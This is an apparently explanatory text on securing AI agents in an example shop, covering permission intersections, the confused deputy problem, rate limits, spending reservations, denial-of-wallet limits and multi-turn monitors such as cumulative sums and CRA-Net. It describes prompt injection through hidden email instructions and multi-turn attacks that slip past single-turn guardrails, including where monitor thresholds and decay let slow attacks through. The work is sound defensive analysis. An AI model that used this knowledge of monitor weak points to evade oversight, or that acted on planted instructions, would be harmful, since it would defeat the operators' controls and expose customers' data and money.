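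AC4A intercepts each call the agent makes and works out which permissions the call requires. For each action, it takes the resources the agent needs and subtracts those the user has granted, one permission at a time. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Suppose the shop used AC4A, and an agent with permission to read only a customer's October orders asked for those from October and November. November would remain after the subtraction, so AC4A would block the call.

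The same permissions work for agents that use a web browser. The application marks which parts of a page belong to which resources, and the agent can access only the parts its permissions cover. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system on a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking involving an Outlook calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet.

AC4A suits the shop's rule that customers see only their own orders, because an order is a resource. It suits the refund limit less well, because actions in AC4A have no internal structure. The shop would probably have to treat ranges of amounts as resources, or keep the limit as a separate rule on the tool call. A large company with hundreds of tools would have good reason to hide irrelevant tools by role and then restrict the rest by resource.

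AC4A relies on the application to map each call to the right resources. If the calendar misclassified deleting as reading, AC4A would enforce the wrong permission. Permitted data can also reveal forbidden data. For example, an agent allowed to see only this week's events can infer that one labeled "weekly" will probably happen next week too. Sharma and Grossman call access control necessary but insufficient, because it keeps an agent within its permissions but doesn't ensure that it does the right thing.

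### Whose permissions apply

The simplest way to connect an agent to a company's systems is to give it an account of its own. If a shop's agent serves every customer, its account needs access to every order. A customer could then ask about a stranger's order, and the database would allow the request because it came from the agent's account.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gave this problem its name in 1988. It describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing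 records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two kinds of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a resource and grant access to it. Under that scheme, a user who wanted output in a certain file would have to give the compiler a capability for it, and this user had none for the billing file.

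An agent is a deputy of the same kind, and it takes instructions in ordinary language, which makes it harder to tell whose authority lies behind each one. The usual remedy is to give the agent only those permissions that it and its user both have:

effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

When an agent that can read any order serves a customer who can read only their own, the agent reads only that customer's orders. The agent's own permissions also limit what it can do for a user. A supervisor may be able to change staff passwords in another application, but an agent without that permission can't change them on the supervisor's behalf.

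The formula has to compare permissions of the same kind, and these have to be permissions for transactions in Ferraiolo and Kuhn's sense. If it compared database write permissions, no customer could get a refund, because customers can't write to the shop's payment ledger. With transactions, the customer may request a refund on their own order, the agent may request refunds, and the refund tool writes to the ledger with its own permission. The tool is then also a deputy and has to check the customer's rights itself.

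Taking the intersection doesn't remove all the confusion. Suppose a clerk's agent reads an email that contains hidden instructions from a stranger. The agent still acts with the clerk's permissions, and the software can't distinguish the clerk's instructions from the stranger's. A third restriction helps by limiting the agent to the permissions its current task requires. While the clerk works on one customer's complaint, the agent could hold a credential for only that customer's orders, valid for perhaps fifteen minutes. Instructions to open another customer's order would then fail, even though the clerk may be handling that customer's case too. Such a credential resembles Hardy's capability because it both specifies the resource and grants access to it.

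Products are moving in this direction. Microsoft announced a feature called Dynamic Permissions in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* reports that it gives an agent the authority an approved task needs, for as long as the task needs it, and never authority the user lacks. The agent's permissions can shrink or expire when the task changes or ends, while the employee keeps theirs. Higher-impact actions can require approval from a person with a verified identity. A related feature tightens permissions as the estimated risk rises. These are the features as announced, without measurements of how well they work. Somebody also has to decide what a task needs. If the credential is too narrow, the agent will keep stopping to ask for more, and if it is too broad, it will restrict the agent little more than the clerk's role already does.

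*Agentic security*, AWS's summary of the guidance it wrote with SANS, likewise recommends temporary credentials with a narrow scope. It adds that each agent should have its own identity, separate from the user's. Sandhu and colleagues allowed for this in 1996, when they defined users as human beings for simplicity but mentioned that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". The log should still record the user's identity alongside the agent's, so that an investigator can see that the agent issued a refund and which clerk was using it.

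The guidance also covers the permissions that one agent should have in total, particularly the combination of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three, like the shop's, can read planted instructions, collect private data and send it away. The shop could apply separation of duties by having one agent read messages and records and another, which sees neither, send emails from fixed templates. Its agents could then no longer write personal replies by email.

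### Chains of agents

When agents divide work by passing tasks to one another, permissions can grow along the way. Suppose a customer asks a support agent for a refund, and the support agent passes the request to a refund agent whose account can refund any order. If the refund agent trusts every request from the support agent, the customer gains access to the refund agent's permissions. This is the confused deputy problem again, one agent further down the chain. Uppala explicitly excludes this case from the protection the proxy offers.

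The intersection can be extended to every agent in the chain:

effective permissions = user ∩ support agent ∩ refund agent

Adding another agent can then only reduce the permissions or leave them unchanged. This requires the support agent to pass on proof of who the customer is, and the refund agent to check that proof rather than rely on the support agent's claim. The support agent might forward a signed credential for a refund of up to $40 on one order. The refund agent could narrow that credential but not widen it. AWS asks for a traceable chain of authorisation behind every action, which would let the shop reconstruct how the customer's request reached the payment system. AWS also expects that agents will delegate tasks and negotiate access across organisations. That will be harder, because two companies may not use the same roles or trust each other's login systems.

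### Misuse within the permissions

Even if the shop enforces the table perfectly, people can misuse the access it gives them. A clerk can refund $95 to a friend on an order in one of the clerk's own cases without violating any condition in the table. Separation of duties helps with refunds above $100, because a dishonest clerk would need a supervisor's cooperation. But Sandhu and colleagues warn that this control fails if one person has two accounts, since that person could prepare a refund under one and approve it under the other.

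Stolen accounts are a similar problem. The software verifies a password or a token but can't directly check who is typing. Whoever takes over a supervisor's account can look up every customer and approve refunds of up to $1,000. Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a stolen token works, but they don't stop a thief who has the password and can log in again. Asking for fresh proof of identity before a large refund gives better protection, though it makes the process somewhat less convenient for honest supervisors.

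Finally, the administrator may define roles too broadly, and RBAC will enforce them as written. If the shop finds case assignments tedious to maintain, it may let clerks read all orders, and a single clerk's login will then expose every customer's address. Narrower roles mean more roles to manage. Sandhu and colleagues observed that large systems can have hundreds or thousands of roles, and that managing them is a formidable task.

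An agent with too much access can do more harm than a clerk with the same access. The clerk might never use it, or might open a few dozen records in a day, but the agent can go through thousands. AWS uses this argument to support applying least privilege at least as strictly to agents as to traditional systems, and it advises designers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. The shop therefore has to consider what its table permits over a whole day, and the table doesn't limit the number of refunds. RBAC as Sandhu and colleagues defined it doesn't include rules that depend on earlier actions, such as a daily refund limit, although they expected other controls to build on it.

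## Rate limits and budgets

Rate limits and budgets restrict how much an agent can repeat actions that the shop's permission table allows individually. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period, such as five refunds a day. A budget caps a running total, such as the money refunded or the number of records read.

### Windows and buckets

The simplest rate limit divides time into fixed windows, such as calendar days, and counts the actions in each one. With a limit of five refunds a day, the software refuses the sixth and resets the counter at midnight. A customer can therefore get five refunds at 11:59 p.m. and five more at 12:01 a.m. In general, a limit of n actions per fixed window can allow 2n actions in a period much shorter than the window.

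A sliding window avoids this by always covering the 24 hours up to the present. The software stores the time of each refund and counts those in the window before it allows another, so no 24-hour period can contain more than five. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses this method when passing agents' requests on to a model provider. When the count for the past minute reaches the limit, the next request waits until the oldest one is more than a minute old. The disadvantage is that the software has to store a time for every recent action instead of a single number.

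The token bucket allows short bursts but limits the average rate. Its tokens are counters, unrelated to the tokens that language models process. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most b tokens, and each refund removes one. The bucket refills at a steady rate r until it is full. If the bucket is empty, the software refuses or delays the refund.

It is easy to show how many actions a bucket can let through in a period of length T. The bucket holds at most b tokens at the start, and at most rT more arrive during the period. Every action uses up one token, and the number of tokens can't fall below zero. The number of actions N therefore satisfies

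N ≤ b + rT

Suppose the shop gives each customer a bucket of five tokens and adds one an hour. A customer can then get at most 5 + 1 × 24 = 29 refunds in the first 24 hours, by taking five immediately and another whenever a token arrives. At $95 each, that is $2,755. Every further day allows another 24 refunds, or $2,280.

### Speed and total

A budget of $300 per customer per day works much better in this case. The first three refunds total $285, but the software blocks the fourth because it would bring the total to $380.

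The shop could get the same result from a token bucket only by setting very strict limits. With a capacity of two tokens and one new token a day, the bucket allows at most three refunds in 24 hours. But a customer whose parcel contained three broken items would have to wait a day for the third refund, while the budget would allow all three at once. Each refund also uses one token, whether it is for $5 or $95.

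A rate limit alone never caps the total, because b + rT keeps growing with T as long as r is greater than zero. If r is zero, the bound is b however long the period lasts, and the bucket is a budget that never refills. A budget alone doesn't limit speed, because a customer can use all of it in the first second. The total matters more for refunds, while speed matters most when harm can spread before anyone notices, for example if the agent sends a thousand wrong emails in a minute.

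A daily budget still partly limits speed rather than the total, because it resets. A thief who takes $285 every day has $8,550 after 30 days. The shop could add a second budget of $600 a month, which would stop the thief after six refunds, or $570. It could also cap the total refunds on each order at the amount the customer paid, a limit that never needs to reset.

### What to count, and for whom

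The shop should count whatever causes the harm, such as the number of customer records returned. Tool calls are the easiest thing to count, but one database call can return a single record or ten thousand.

| Counted | What the limit contains | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Floods of actions | Emails sent to one customer in a day |
| Model tokens | The cost of running the agent | Tokens processed in one session |
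| Money | Financial loss | Dollars refunded to one customer |
| Records | Exposure of personal data | Customer records one clerk opens in a day |
| Failed attempts | Guessing | Requests for orders that belong to someone else |

The software has to record calls that the permission check blocked so that it can count failed attempts. A blocked call does no harm in itself, but repeated ones can suggest abuse, because an honest customer rarely requests another customer's order twenty times.

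The number of calls is also a poor stand-in for money. An agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again on every turn. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, express the effect in a formula. If the first prompt has p tokens and every turn adds another a, then N calls process

N·p + a·N(N − 1)/2

tokens of input. With p = 1,000 and a = 500, ten calls process 32,500 tokens and twenty calls process 115,000, so doubling the calls multiplies the input by about 3.5. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the caps on steps that several popular agent frameworks offer against a spending cap of about half a cent. They overshot badly, in the worst case reaching 1,395% of the cap.

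The shop must also decide whose actions to add together. A limit per session resets whenever the customer opens a new conversation, so refunds need a limit per user, though this works only if each person has just one account. Clerks need larger allowances than customers because they handle many cases. A limit on the refund tool across the whole shop would catch a software fault that affects every customer a little. The shop can apply these limits together, so that a refund must fit within all of them.

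Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software for running agents that borrows from the design of operating systems. It charges each action to the agent that performs it, the agent that started that one, and so on up the chain, so an agent can't get a fresh allowance by starting a helper. *Persistent Billable State* recommends a similar hierarchy in which the model provider, the company, the developer and the user can each set limits. The tightest limit applies, so users can lower the limits they inherit but can't raise them.

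### At the limit

When an action would exceed a limit, the software can refuse it, delay it, ask a person or stop the agent. Agyemang and colleagues give each agent a maximum number of model tokens. The agent receives a warning at 85% of that maximum. At 100%, the software saves the agent's state and stops it, so its work isn't lost.

Asking a person for approval works poorly if it happens often, because people stop checking what they approve. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, although most of those requests may well have been fine. The shop should therefore only rarely ask a supervisor to approve extra refunds.

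Delaying requests suits limits that protect capacity, like those Agyemang and colleagues built. They had run eleven coding agents at once on one account with a model provider, and three failed when connections broke. They thought starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. Their program queues requests and automatically retries those that fail. In tests with a simulated provider and ten or more agents, 72–100% of the agents failed without the program and 0–18% failed with it. In a replay of the eleven-agent case, 81.8% of the agents failed when a limit on simultaneous requests was the only measure in use. Automatic retries reduced failures the most.

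The same approach would defeat a limit on refunds. If the shop's software treats a blocked refund as a temporary error and tries again later, the customer still gets the money. A capacity limit can let every request through eventually, but a limit on misuse has to block some requests permanently. The two kinds of limit also differ greatly in size. By default, Agyemang and colleagues' program allows 50 requests a minute to Anthropic's models, or 72,000 a day. That may suit a provider's servers, but it is too high to protect the shop against refund abuse.

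### Reserving the cost before a call

The shop knows the amount of a refund before paying it, but it doesn't know the price of a model call in advance, because that depends on the length of the answer. If the software only compares past spending with the budget, an agent with one cent left can start a call that costs ten cents.

Agents that work in parallel make this worse. Suppose two agents share a budget with 10 cents left, and each wants to make a call that could cost up to 6 cents. If both check the balance before either call is charged, both go ahead, and together they may spend 12 cents. To prevent this, the software can reserve the maximum cost before each call. The first agent's reservation leaves 4 cents, so the software refuses the second call. If the first call then costs only 3 cents, the software returns the other 3, which brings the balance to 7 cents, and the second call can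 proceed. The software has to check the balance and subtract the reservation in one indivisible step, or both agents could still read the old balance.

Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents of budget overruns from 2023 to 2026 in the public issue trackers of agent software. In one, a Claude Code user spent $235 in four days. The largest cost a single user about $2,150. Developers often fixed the fault within days, but Khan found no case where they fixed it before somebody had paid. Khan chose the projects partly because people had complained about costs, so the collection shows that overruns recur in many projects but not how common they are. In a separate sample of 20 popular projects, 12 had relevant reports, although only one person classified them.

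Khan then compared reservation with five existing controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a 2-cent budget. Three capped the number of steps, and two checked costs only after each call. All five overspent in all 30 of their runs, while reservation overspent in none of its 30. These runs used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical each time, so 30 runs provide little more evidence than one. Reservation also never overspent in a further 160 runs at several levels of randomness, which are better evidence.

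In another experiment, three parallel agents shared a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each call cost 23 units. Without a lock on the balance, all three made their calls in every run and spent 69 units. With a lock and a reservation of 31 units per call, only one call went ahead, and spending stayed within the budget. Khan also tried dividing the 60 units equally among the agents beforehand, but no agent could make a call because 20 units didn't cover the reservation. With 100 units to divide, all three finished.

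Khan's own software, written in Rust, rejects the unsafe version before it can run, which protects against a programmer forgetting the lock. The budget itself doesn't need this check, since a four-line Python counter that reserved the same amounts did equally well with a single agent.

Reserving money based on a cautious estimate ties up funds that the call won't use. Khan's standard estimate reserved a mean of 6.2 times the actual cost and a median of 2.5 times. In a test with 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents, the software completed 22 tasks and refused 18, with almost a fifth of the budget unspent. Counting the tokens exactly brings the reservation close to the true cost but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. For some reasoning models, the estimate may be too low, because their providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover. Khan recommends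 relying mainly on the provider's own controls on reasoning for these models.

The software also needs a rule for calls with an unclear outcome. Suppose the shop's agent requests a $95 refund and the payment system doesn't reply, so the money may or may not have gone out. In Agent libOS, Zhang separates a preliminary check, which only confirms that an action would fit the budget, from a reservation, which the software stores before the action begins. Afterwards, the software charges the budget for the amount the action used. If the action definitely never started, it releases the reservation. If that is unclear, it charges the maximum and doesn't automatically repeat the action. The shop's $95 refund would therefore continue to count against the customer's budget until someone finds out what happened. Releasing the reservation could let the customer exceed the budget, and repeating the request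 could pay the customer twice.

Zhang's counters record what the agent software does and don't have to match the provider's bill. A refund within the budget still has to pass the permission check.

### Limits on runaway costs

Some overruns are deliberate, as in a denial-of-wallet attack, where an attacker makes an agent run up its owner's bill. Zhang and colleagues designed four kinds of limit to counter such attacks and tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The agent's software applies the limits before it sends anything more to the model.

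| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Prompt growth in one turn, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Prompt growth relative to the first prompt | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
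| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost of the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The two rows on growth belong to one detector. It stops the session if the prompt grows by more than the number of tokens shown, or if the growth exceeds both 2,000 tokens and the given multiple of the first prompt's length. Suppose a session starts with a prompt of 1,500 tokens and a tool result adds 5,000. Under the moderate setting, the detector stops the session because the growth, though below 10,000 tokens, is more than three times the length of the first prompt. The 2,000-token minimum prevents the detector from stopping a session whenever a very short first message leads to an ordinary answer.

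Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks under each of the three settings, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. Without the growth detector, the limits stopped most types of attack two to four turns later, and those attacks cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much. At the moderate setting, the detector wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens stopped none of the harmless runs but reacted to attacks later, on average between the fourth and fifth turns instead of the second and third.

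A recorded attack can't adapt to a defence, so the replays are an easy test. Zhang and colleagues therefore also wrote seven sequences with the thresholds in mind. The full set of limits stopped all seven, at a cost of at most $0.105 each. This is slightly above the $0.10 threshold because the cost limit blocks the next call but doesn't reserve money for the current one, so a single expensive call could exceed the threshold by much more. Reserving the money before each call would prevent this for models whose maximum cost the operator can estimate.

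Few developers seem to use such limits. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,830 public repositories of software that connects agents to tools. They found signs of at least one of the four kinds of limit in 71 repositories, and signs of all four in none. The search may understate adoption, because these limits belong mainly in the software that runs the agent.

### Patient attackers

A rate limit may not deter an attacker who can wait. By the token bucket formula, N refunds take at least (N − b)/r hours. With the shop's bucket of five tokens (b) and one new token an hour (r), a thief needs at least 35 hours to collect forty refunds, so the limit delays the loss of $3,800 but doesn't prevent it.

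Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announces its guide to securing agents, warns of attacks that succeed through persistence. According to notes on the guide in jc-aiwiki's *zero trust for ai agents*, it recommends asking whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. It says rate limits only make an attack tedious, because an automated attacker has "unlimited patience and near-zero per-attempt cost". When in doubt, the guide recommends removing a capability rather than throttling it. Anthropic had already made a more general argument in April 2026, quoted by the blog saltdata, that friction is much less effective than a hard barrier against an adversary that can grind through tedious steps.

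The objection is sound for a limit that refills, but less so for a fixed total. Suppose a customer can prove their identity to the shop's agent with a four-digit code. At ten guesses an hour, an automated attacker can try all 10,000 codes in about six weeks. If the account locks after ten wrong guesses in total, the attacker's chance of success is 0.1%, however long they wait. The lock removes the ability to keep guessing, so it comes close to meeting the guide's test. Similarly, once refunds on an order reach a cap, a thief can't get more from that order by waiting.

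Rate limits are still useful if somebody monitors the agent. Suppose staff review refunds every eight hours and can suspend an account. Under the token bucket, a thief can take at most 5 + 8 = 13 refunds, or $1,235, between two reviews. Without a limit, an agent could issue hundreds in that time. If the staff don't recognise the refunds as theft, though, the losses continue at the permitted rate. A budget that doesn't renew automatically limits the loss even if nobody reviews the refunds.

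*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a commentary on Anthropic's guide, points out that attackers also have to pay for their models' tokens. This cost matters when each attempt has only a small chance of success, as with guessing codes, but it would hardly discourage someone who spends a few cents to obtain a $95 refund.

Limits on frequency still have a place in the guide. Its principle of "least agency", which jc-aiwiki traces to the security organisation OWASP, covers how often an agent may use a tool as well as what the tool can do. For the shop, the practical conclusion is to use a hard total wherever one makes sense, and a rate limit to slow losses that staff can detect and stop.

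### Heavy but legitimate use

Tight limits also affect honest people with unusual needs. An office manager who receives four broken $95 kettles is entitled to $380 but reaches the shop's daily budget after three. Hard totals can also help attackers, since anyone who enters ten wrong codes can lock a stranger out of their account. The shop therefore needs a way for honest customers to continue, such as a clerk who can verify their identity and has a larger refund allowance.

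Limits can also interrupt long, legitimate tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 60 such tasks of 8 to 12 steps, and the moderate limit of five consecutive turns with tool calls interrupted all of them. They then changed the rule to account for prompt growth as well as the number of turns. The new rule interrupted none of the tasks, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the $0.10 cost limit ended seven of the legitimate tasks early.

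In one experiment, researchers released an agent's budget in stages as its work progressed. The agent started with $0.10, and the software raised the limit to $0.13 and then $0.16 once it verified that the agent had reached certain milestones. The agent's own claims of progress didn't count. In a test with 24 new tasks and one model, 22 succeeded under this scheme, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. The average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

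This comparison doesn't show how much the milestones contributed, because the agents under the new scheme could also spend up to 60% more. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have worked just as well for legitimate tasks, but it would have given an attacker the full amount from the start. The scheme also requires milestones that software can verify. The shop could raise a customer's refund budget once the warehouse has scanned the returned kettles, for example, but a photograph from the customer would give the software much less to verify.

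The shop also can't use totals to distinguish the office manager from a thief who invents four breakages, since both ask for $380. It could tighten the limits for sessions that look risky, but it would first have to recognise them, and the evidence may be in what the customer writes over several turns.

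## Detecting patterns across the turns of a conversation

Suppose a customer of the shop has sent a friend a kettle as a gift. The customer asks the agent whether it arrived, which part of town it went to, and when someone is usually there to accept parcels. The order belongs to the customer, so the permission table allows every lookup. Each answer discloses little, but a stalker could combine them to work out where and when to find the friend. To detect this pattern, the shop needs a stateful monitor, a detector that keeps information from earlier turns and uses it to judge the current one. The monitor must also avoid flagging the many customers who only want a present to arrive on time.

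Attacks spread over several turns can defeat defences that work well on single messages. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites tests in which human attackers using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that stopped over 90% of single-turn attacks.

### Rereading the transcript

The simplest detector runs the whole conversation through a language model after every turn to check whether it has become harmful. *Cognitive Firewall* describes one such system, Temporal Context Awareness, which rescores the conversation each time. The operator doesn't have to decide in advance which details to keep, because the model always receives all of them.

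The amount of text to read grows quickly, though, because the detector rereads the conversation after every turn. Over eight turns, it reads 36 turns of text instead of 8. Mishra and colleagues report that their GPT-4o-mini judge took one to three seconds and cost about $0.0003 per session, which they consider too slow and expensive to deploy even at moderate scale. But at that price a million sessions would cost about $300, or several times as much if the judge ran after every turn. The delay and the need to send customers' conversations to another company seem like stronger objections.

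Most guardrails seem to benefit from context. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents. They had language models with weak safety training write examples that broke each rule, then rewrote the examples into harmless ones on the same topic. Some examples are single statements or instructions, and others are conversations in which the user's intent emerges gradually.

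Kang and colleagues compared the two formats by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful cases that the guardrail flags). They left out five of their 19 guardrails that performed very poorly. Twelve of the other 14 scored higher on conversations about code generation than on single requests, and 13 did so in cybersecurity. The average gain was over 5%. Kang and colleagues attribute it to the extra context, including the model's replies. That is plausible, but they used different examples for the two formats rather than the same conversations with and without earlier turns, so the conversations may simply have contained more obvious evidence of harm. The comparison also covers only two subjects and uses synthetic text.

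A judge with the full transcript can still give too much weight to alarming words. *TRACE* (2026) tries to prevent this by collecting cues from the dialogue, scoring a benign and an adversarial interpretation separately, and weighing both before choosing a response. In the gift example, the benign interpretation is that the customer worries about a missed delivery, and the adversarial one is that they want to find the recipient.

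### Adding up turn scores

A cheaper detector keeps one number instead of the transcript. A single-turn guardrail gives each turn t a risk score x(t) between 0 and 1, and the detector updates a cumulative sum:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary turns. A score above k raises the sum, and a score below k lowers it, though never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. The table illustrates this with invented scores, using k = 0.25 and an alarm threshold of 0.8.

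| Turn | Turn score x(t) | Cumulative sum S(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.95 (alarm) |
| 8 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

The cumulative sum triggers the alarm at turn 7. A single-turn guardrail with a threshold of 0.7 would let all eight turns through, since the highest score is 0.55. Lowering that threshold to 0.5 would catch turn 6, but it would also block every harmless message that scores 0.5. On its own, such a message would not trigger the cumulative-sum alarm, because it adds only 0.25 and two turns at 0.1 bring the sum back to zero.

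The choice of k affects both false alarms and detection speed. If a customer discusses a mildly sensitive subject and every turn scores 0.30, each turn adds 0.05, which causes a false alarm at turn 16. Raising k to 0.30 would prevent it but would delay the alarm in the table to turn 8. At any value of k, a harmful conversation never triggers an alarm if none of its turns score above k.

Averaging the turn scores would not work here. The mean of the first seven is 0.36, and even a weighted average can't exceed the highest score. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) rejects averaging because of this kind of limit. Its formula adds the highest turn score, a measure of how persistent the risk is and a measure of how many risk categories appear. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.20% of 10,066 harmless conversations. However, the attacks came from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts,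 and the harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real chats, so some of the separation may reflect differences in style between the two collections.

Other designs give less weight to old evidence. THRD, which *Cognitive Firewall* also describes, combines the risk of the current turn, the history and an evaluation of the response into a score that decays over time. Decay reduces false alarms in long conversations but makes slow attacks harder to detect.

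Accumulating scores across turns adds little when single turns already look suspicious. *HRGuard* (2026), a guardrail against relationship manipulation, intervenes if the turn score or cumulative score is high or a hard trigger fires. In one analysis, using either score alone or both together produced nearly identical results, because the attackers' turns already scored well above the thresholds. The analysis applied the rules to existing turn labels and did not run new conversations, so it can't show how attackers would have reacted.

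A more sophisticated statistical method may not help much either. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues applied a simple threshold to an external model's score, with the threshold calibrated to control the risk of errors. On mathematical reasoning and deliberate attempts to elicit harmful output, this was competitive with monitors based on sequential hypothesis testing, which update a statistical test as evidence arrives. The shop should therefore try a well-calibrated threshold before building anything more complicated.

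### Measuring change in the conversation

Mishra and colleagues measure how a conversation develops. They compute three signals after every turn.

The first is semantic drift, the distance between the current conversation and its original purpose. An embedding model converts text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. If e₀ is the vector for the user's stated purpose and eₜ the vector for a summary of the conversation at turn t, then

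S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

The result is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

The second signal, S₂, measures accumulated sensitive information. Software extracts people, organisations and places from the agent's replies and records which attributes of each the agent has disclosed. A public attribute has a weight of 0.05, an internal one 0.10, a confidential one 0.20 and a restricted one 0.35. For one person, the formula is

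S₂ = (weight disclosed ÷ total weight) × (share of attributes disclosed)²

For several people, the software multiplies each person's disclosed weight by their squared share, adds up the products and divides by the combined total weight.

Suppose the shop tracks four attributes of the gift's recipient, one at each level: name, part of town, usual hours at home and street address. Their total weight is 0.70. S₂ is 0.05 after the agent has disclosed the first two, 0.28 after three and 1 after all four. The formula uses a square so that the last details add the most to the score, because a nearly complete profile reveals far more than a few scattered facts.

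The third signal, S₃, measures a falling refusal rate. The software marks each reply as a refusal or not, fits a straight line through the marks for the last six turns and takes the negative of its slope. The signal is positive if the agent refuses less often over time, which may mean that the user is gradually persuading it to comply. By Mishra and colleagues' reasoning, the signal needs at least six turns, the length of the window, to react to a decline. That is slow for a support conversation, which may end by then.

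The weighted sum combines the signals after rescaling drift and the refusal signal to lie between 0 and 1:

score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × S₂ + 0.20 × refusal signal

The suggested threshold for a warning is 0.45. Suppose drift is 0.4 after rescaling and the refusal rate is constant, which gives a refusal signal of 0.5. After the agent has disclosed three of the recipient's attributes, the score is 0.14 + 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.37. If it then discloses the street address, the score rises to 0.69. The warning therefore comes only after the agent has disclosed the most sensitive detail, unless the software computes the score before sending the reply.

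The implementation is also crude because it detects refusals by keyword. Mishra and colleagues compared this signal with Llama Guard's safety labels on 200 excerpts, and the two agreed on only 11.5% of them. They kept keyword matching because it makes the results easy to reproduce, but they recommend that operators calibrate the signal against a trained refusal classifier on their own traffic.

### Training a model on whole sessions

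In the weighted sum, a rise in drift counts the same whether or not the agent is also disclosing sensitive information. Mishra and colleagues trained a model, CRA-Net, to learn how the signals interact. This small recurrent neural network, with about 52,000 parameters, updates an internal summary after each turn and outputs the probability that the session is harmful. For each turn, it takes eight numbers as input: the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly disclosed entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from a single-turn filter.

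During training, every turn gets the label of the whole session. Later turns count more, because a harmful session may begin with ordinary questions. To stop the model from using a conversation's length as a shortcut, Mishra and colleagues added a second network that predicts the length from CRA-Net's internal summary, and trained CRA-Net to make that prediction fail. A variant, CRA-Net DA, hides the type of attack in the same way, to push the model towards features that all types share.

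*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes 2,177 dialogues in which human raters marked every turn that showed an intent to attack. They assigned each marked turn one or more of 37 categories and rated the severity of each category from 0 to 10. The raters knew the attacker's goal from the start, so they may have marked early turns that someone without this knowledge could not distinguish from innocent questions.

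### Sessions with harmless twins

To train and test CRA-Net, Mishra and colleagues built CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 synthetic sessions. Each session has eight user messages, so CRA-Net can't use length to identify the harmful ones. Half the sessions are harmful, split equally among fragmentation, behavioural conditioning and aggregation leakage. The other half are harmless counterparts on matching topics. They used 60% of the sessions for training, 20% for choosing thresholds and 20% for testing.

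The sessions come from 75 fixed templates, so a model could score well by memorising their wording. For a second version, GPT-4o-mini wrote eight paraphrases of each template. Mishra and colleagues later added two more types of attack, which brought the set to 2,000 sessions.

The paper uses the highest score at any turn as the session's score and computes the AUROC from these session scores. It also reports the false-positive rate at a threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful sessions. A third measure, turns to detection, describes how early the alarm comes, but the paper defines it inconsistently, once relative to the turn where the attack begins and once as the number of turns left in the session. By the second definition, CRA-Net raised the alarm an average of 1.83 turns before the end, or at about turn 6 of 8, and CRA-Net DA raised it at about turn 4. Two detectors with the same AUROC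 can therefore differ in how much information the user obtains before the alarm.

The table shows each detector's AUROC on the original sessions, the paraphrased sessions and a set of human-written attacks. The two guardrails received whole transcripts and no extra training, and their paraphrased sessions include all five types of attack.

| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
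| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.929 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | not reported | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | not reported | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The weighted sum was barely better than chance. At the threshold meant to catch 90% of harmful sessions, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless twins in their original wording and 72.5% of the paraphrased ones. The results by attack type help explain why. On the original sessions, drift alone had an AUROC of 0.992 for fragmentation but 0.000 for aggregation leakage, where it ranked every harmless twin above every attack. The weighted sum also did badly on aggregation leakage, partly because the harmless twins discuss public figures such as Marie Curie. The software found more names and places in those conversations than in the attacks on fictional private people, and counted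 them as sensitive disclosures.

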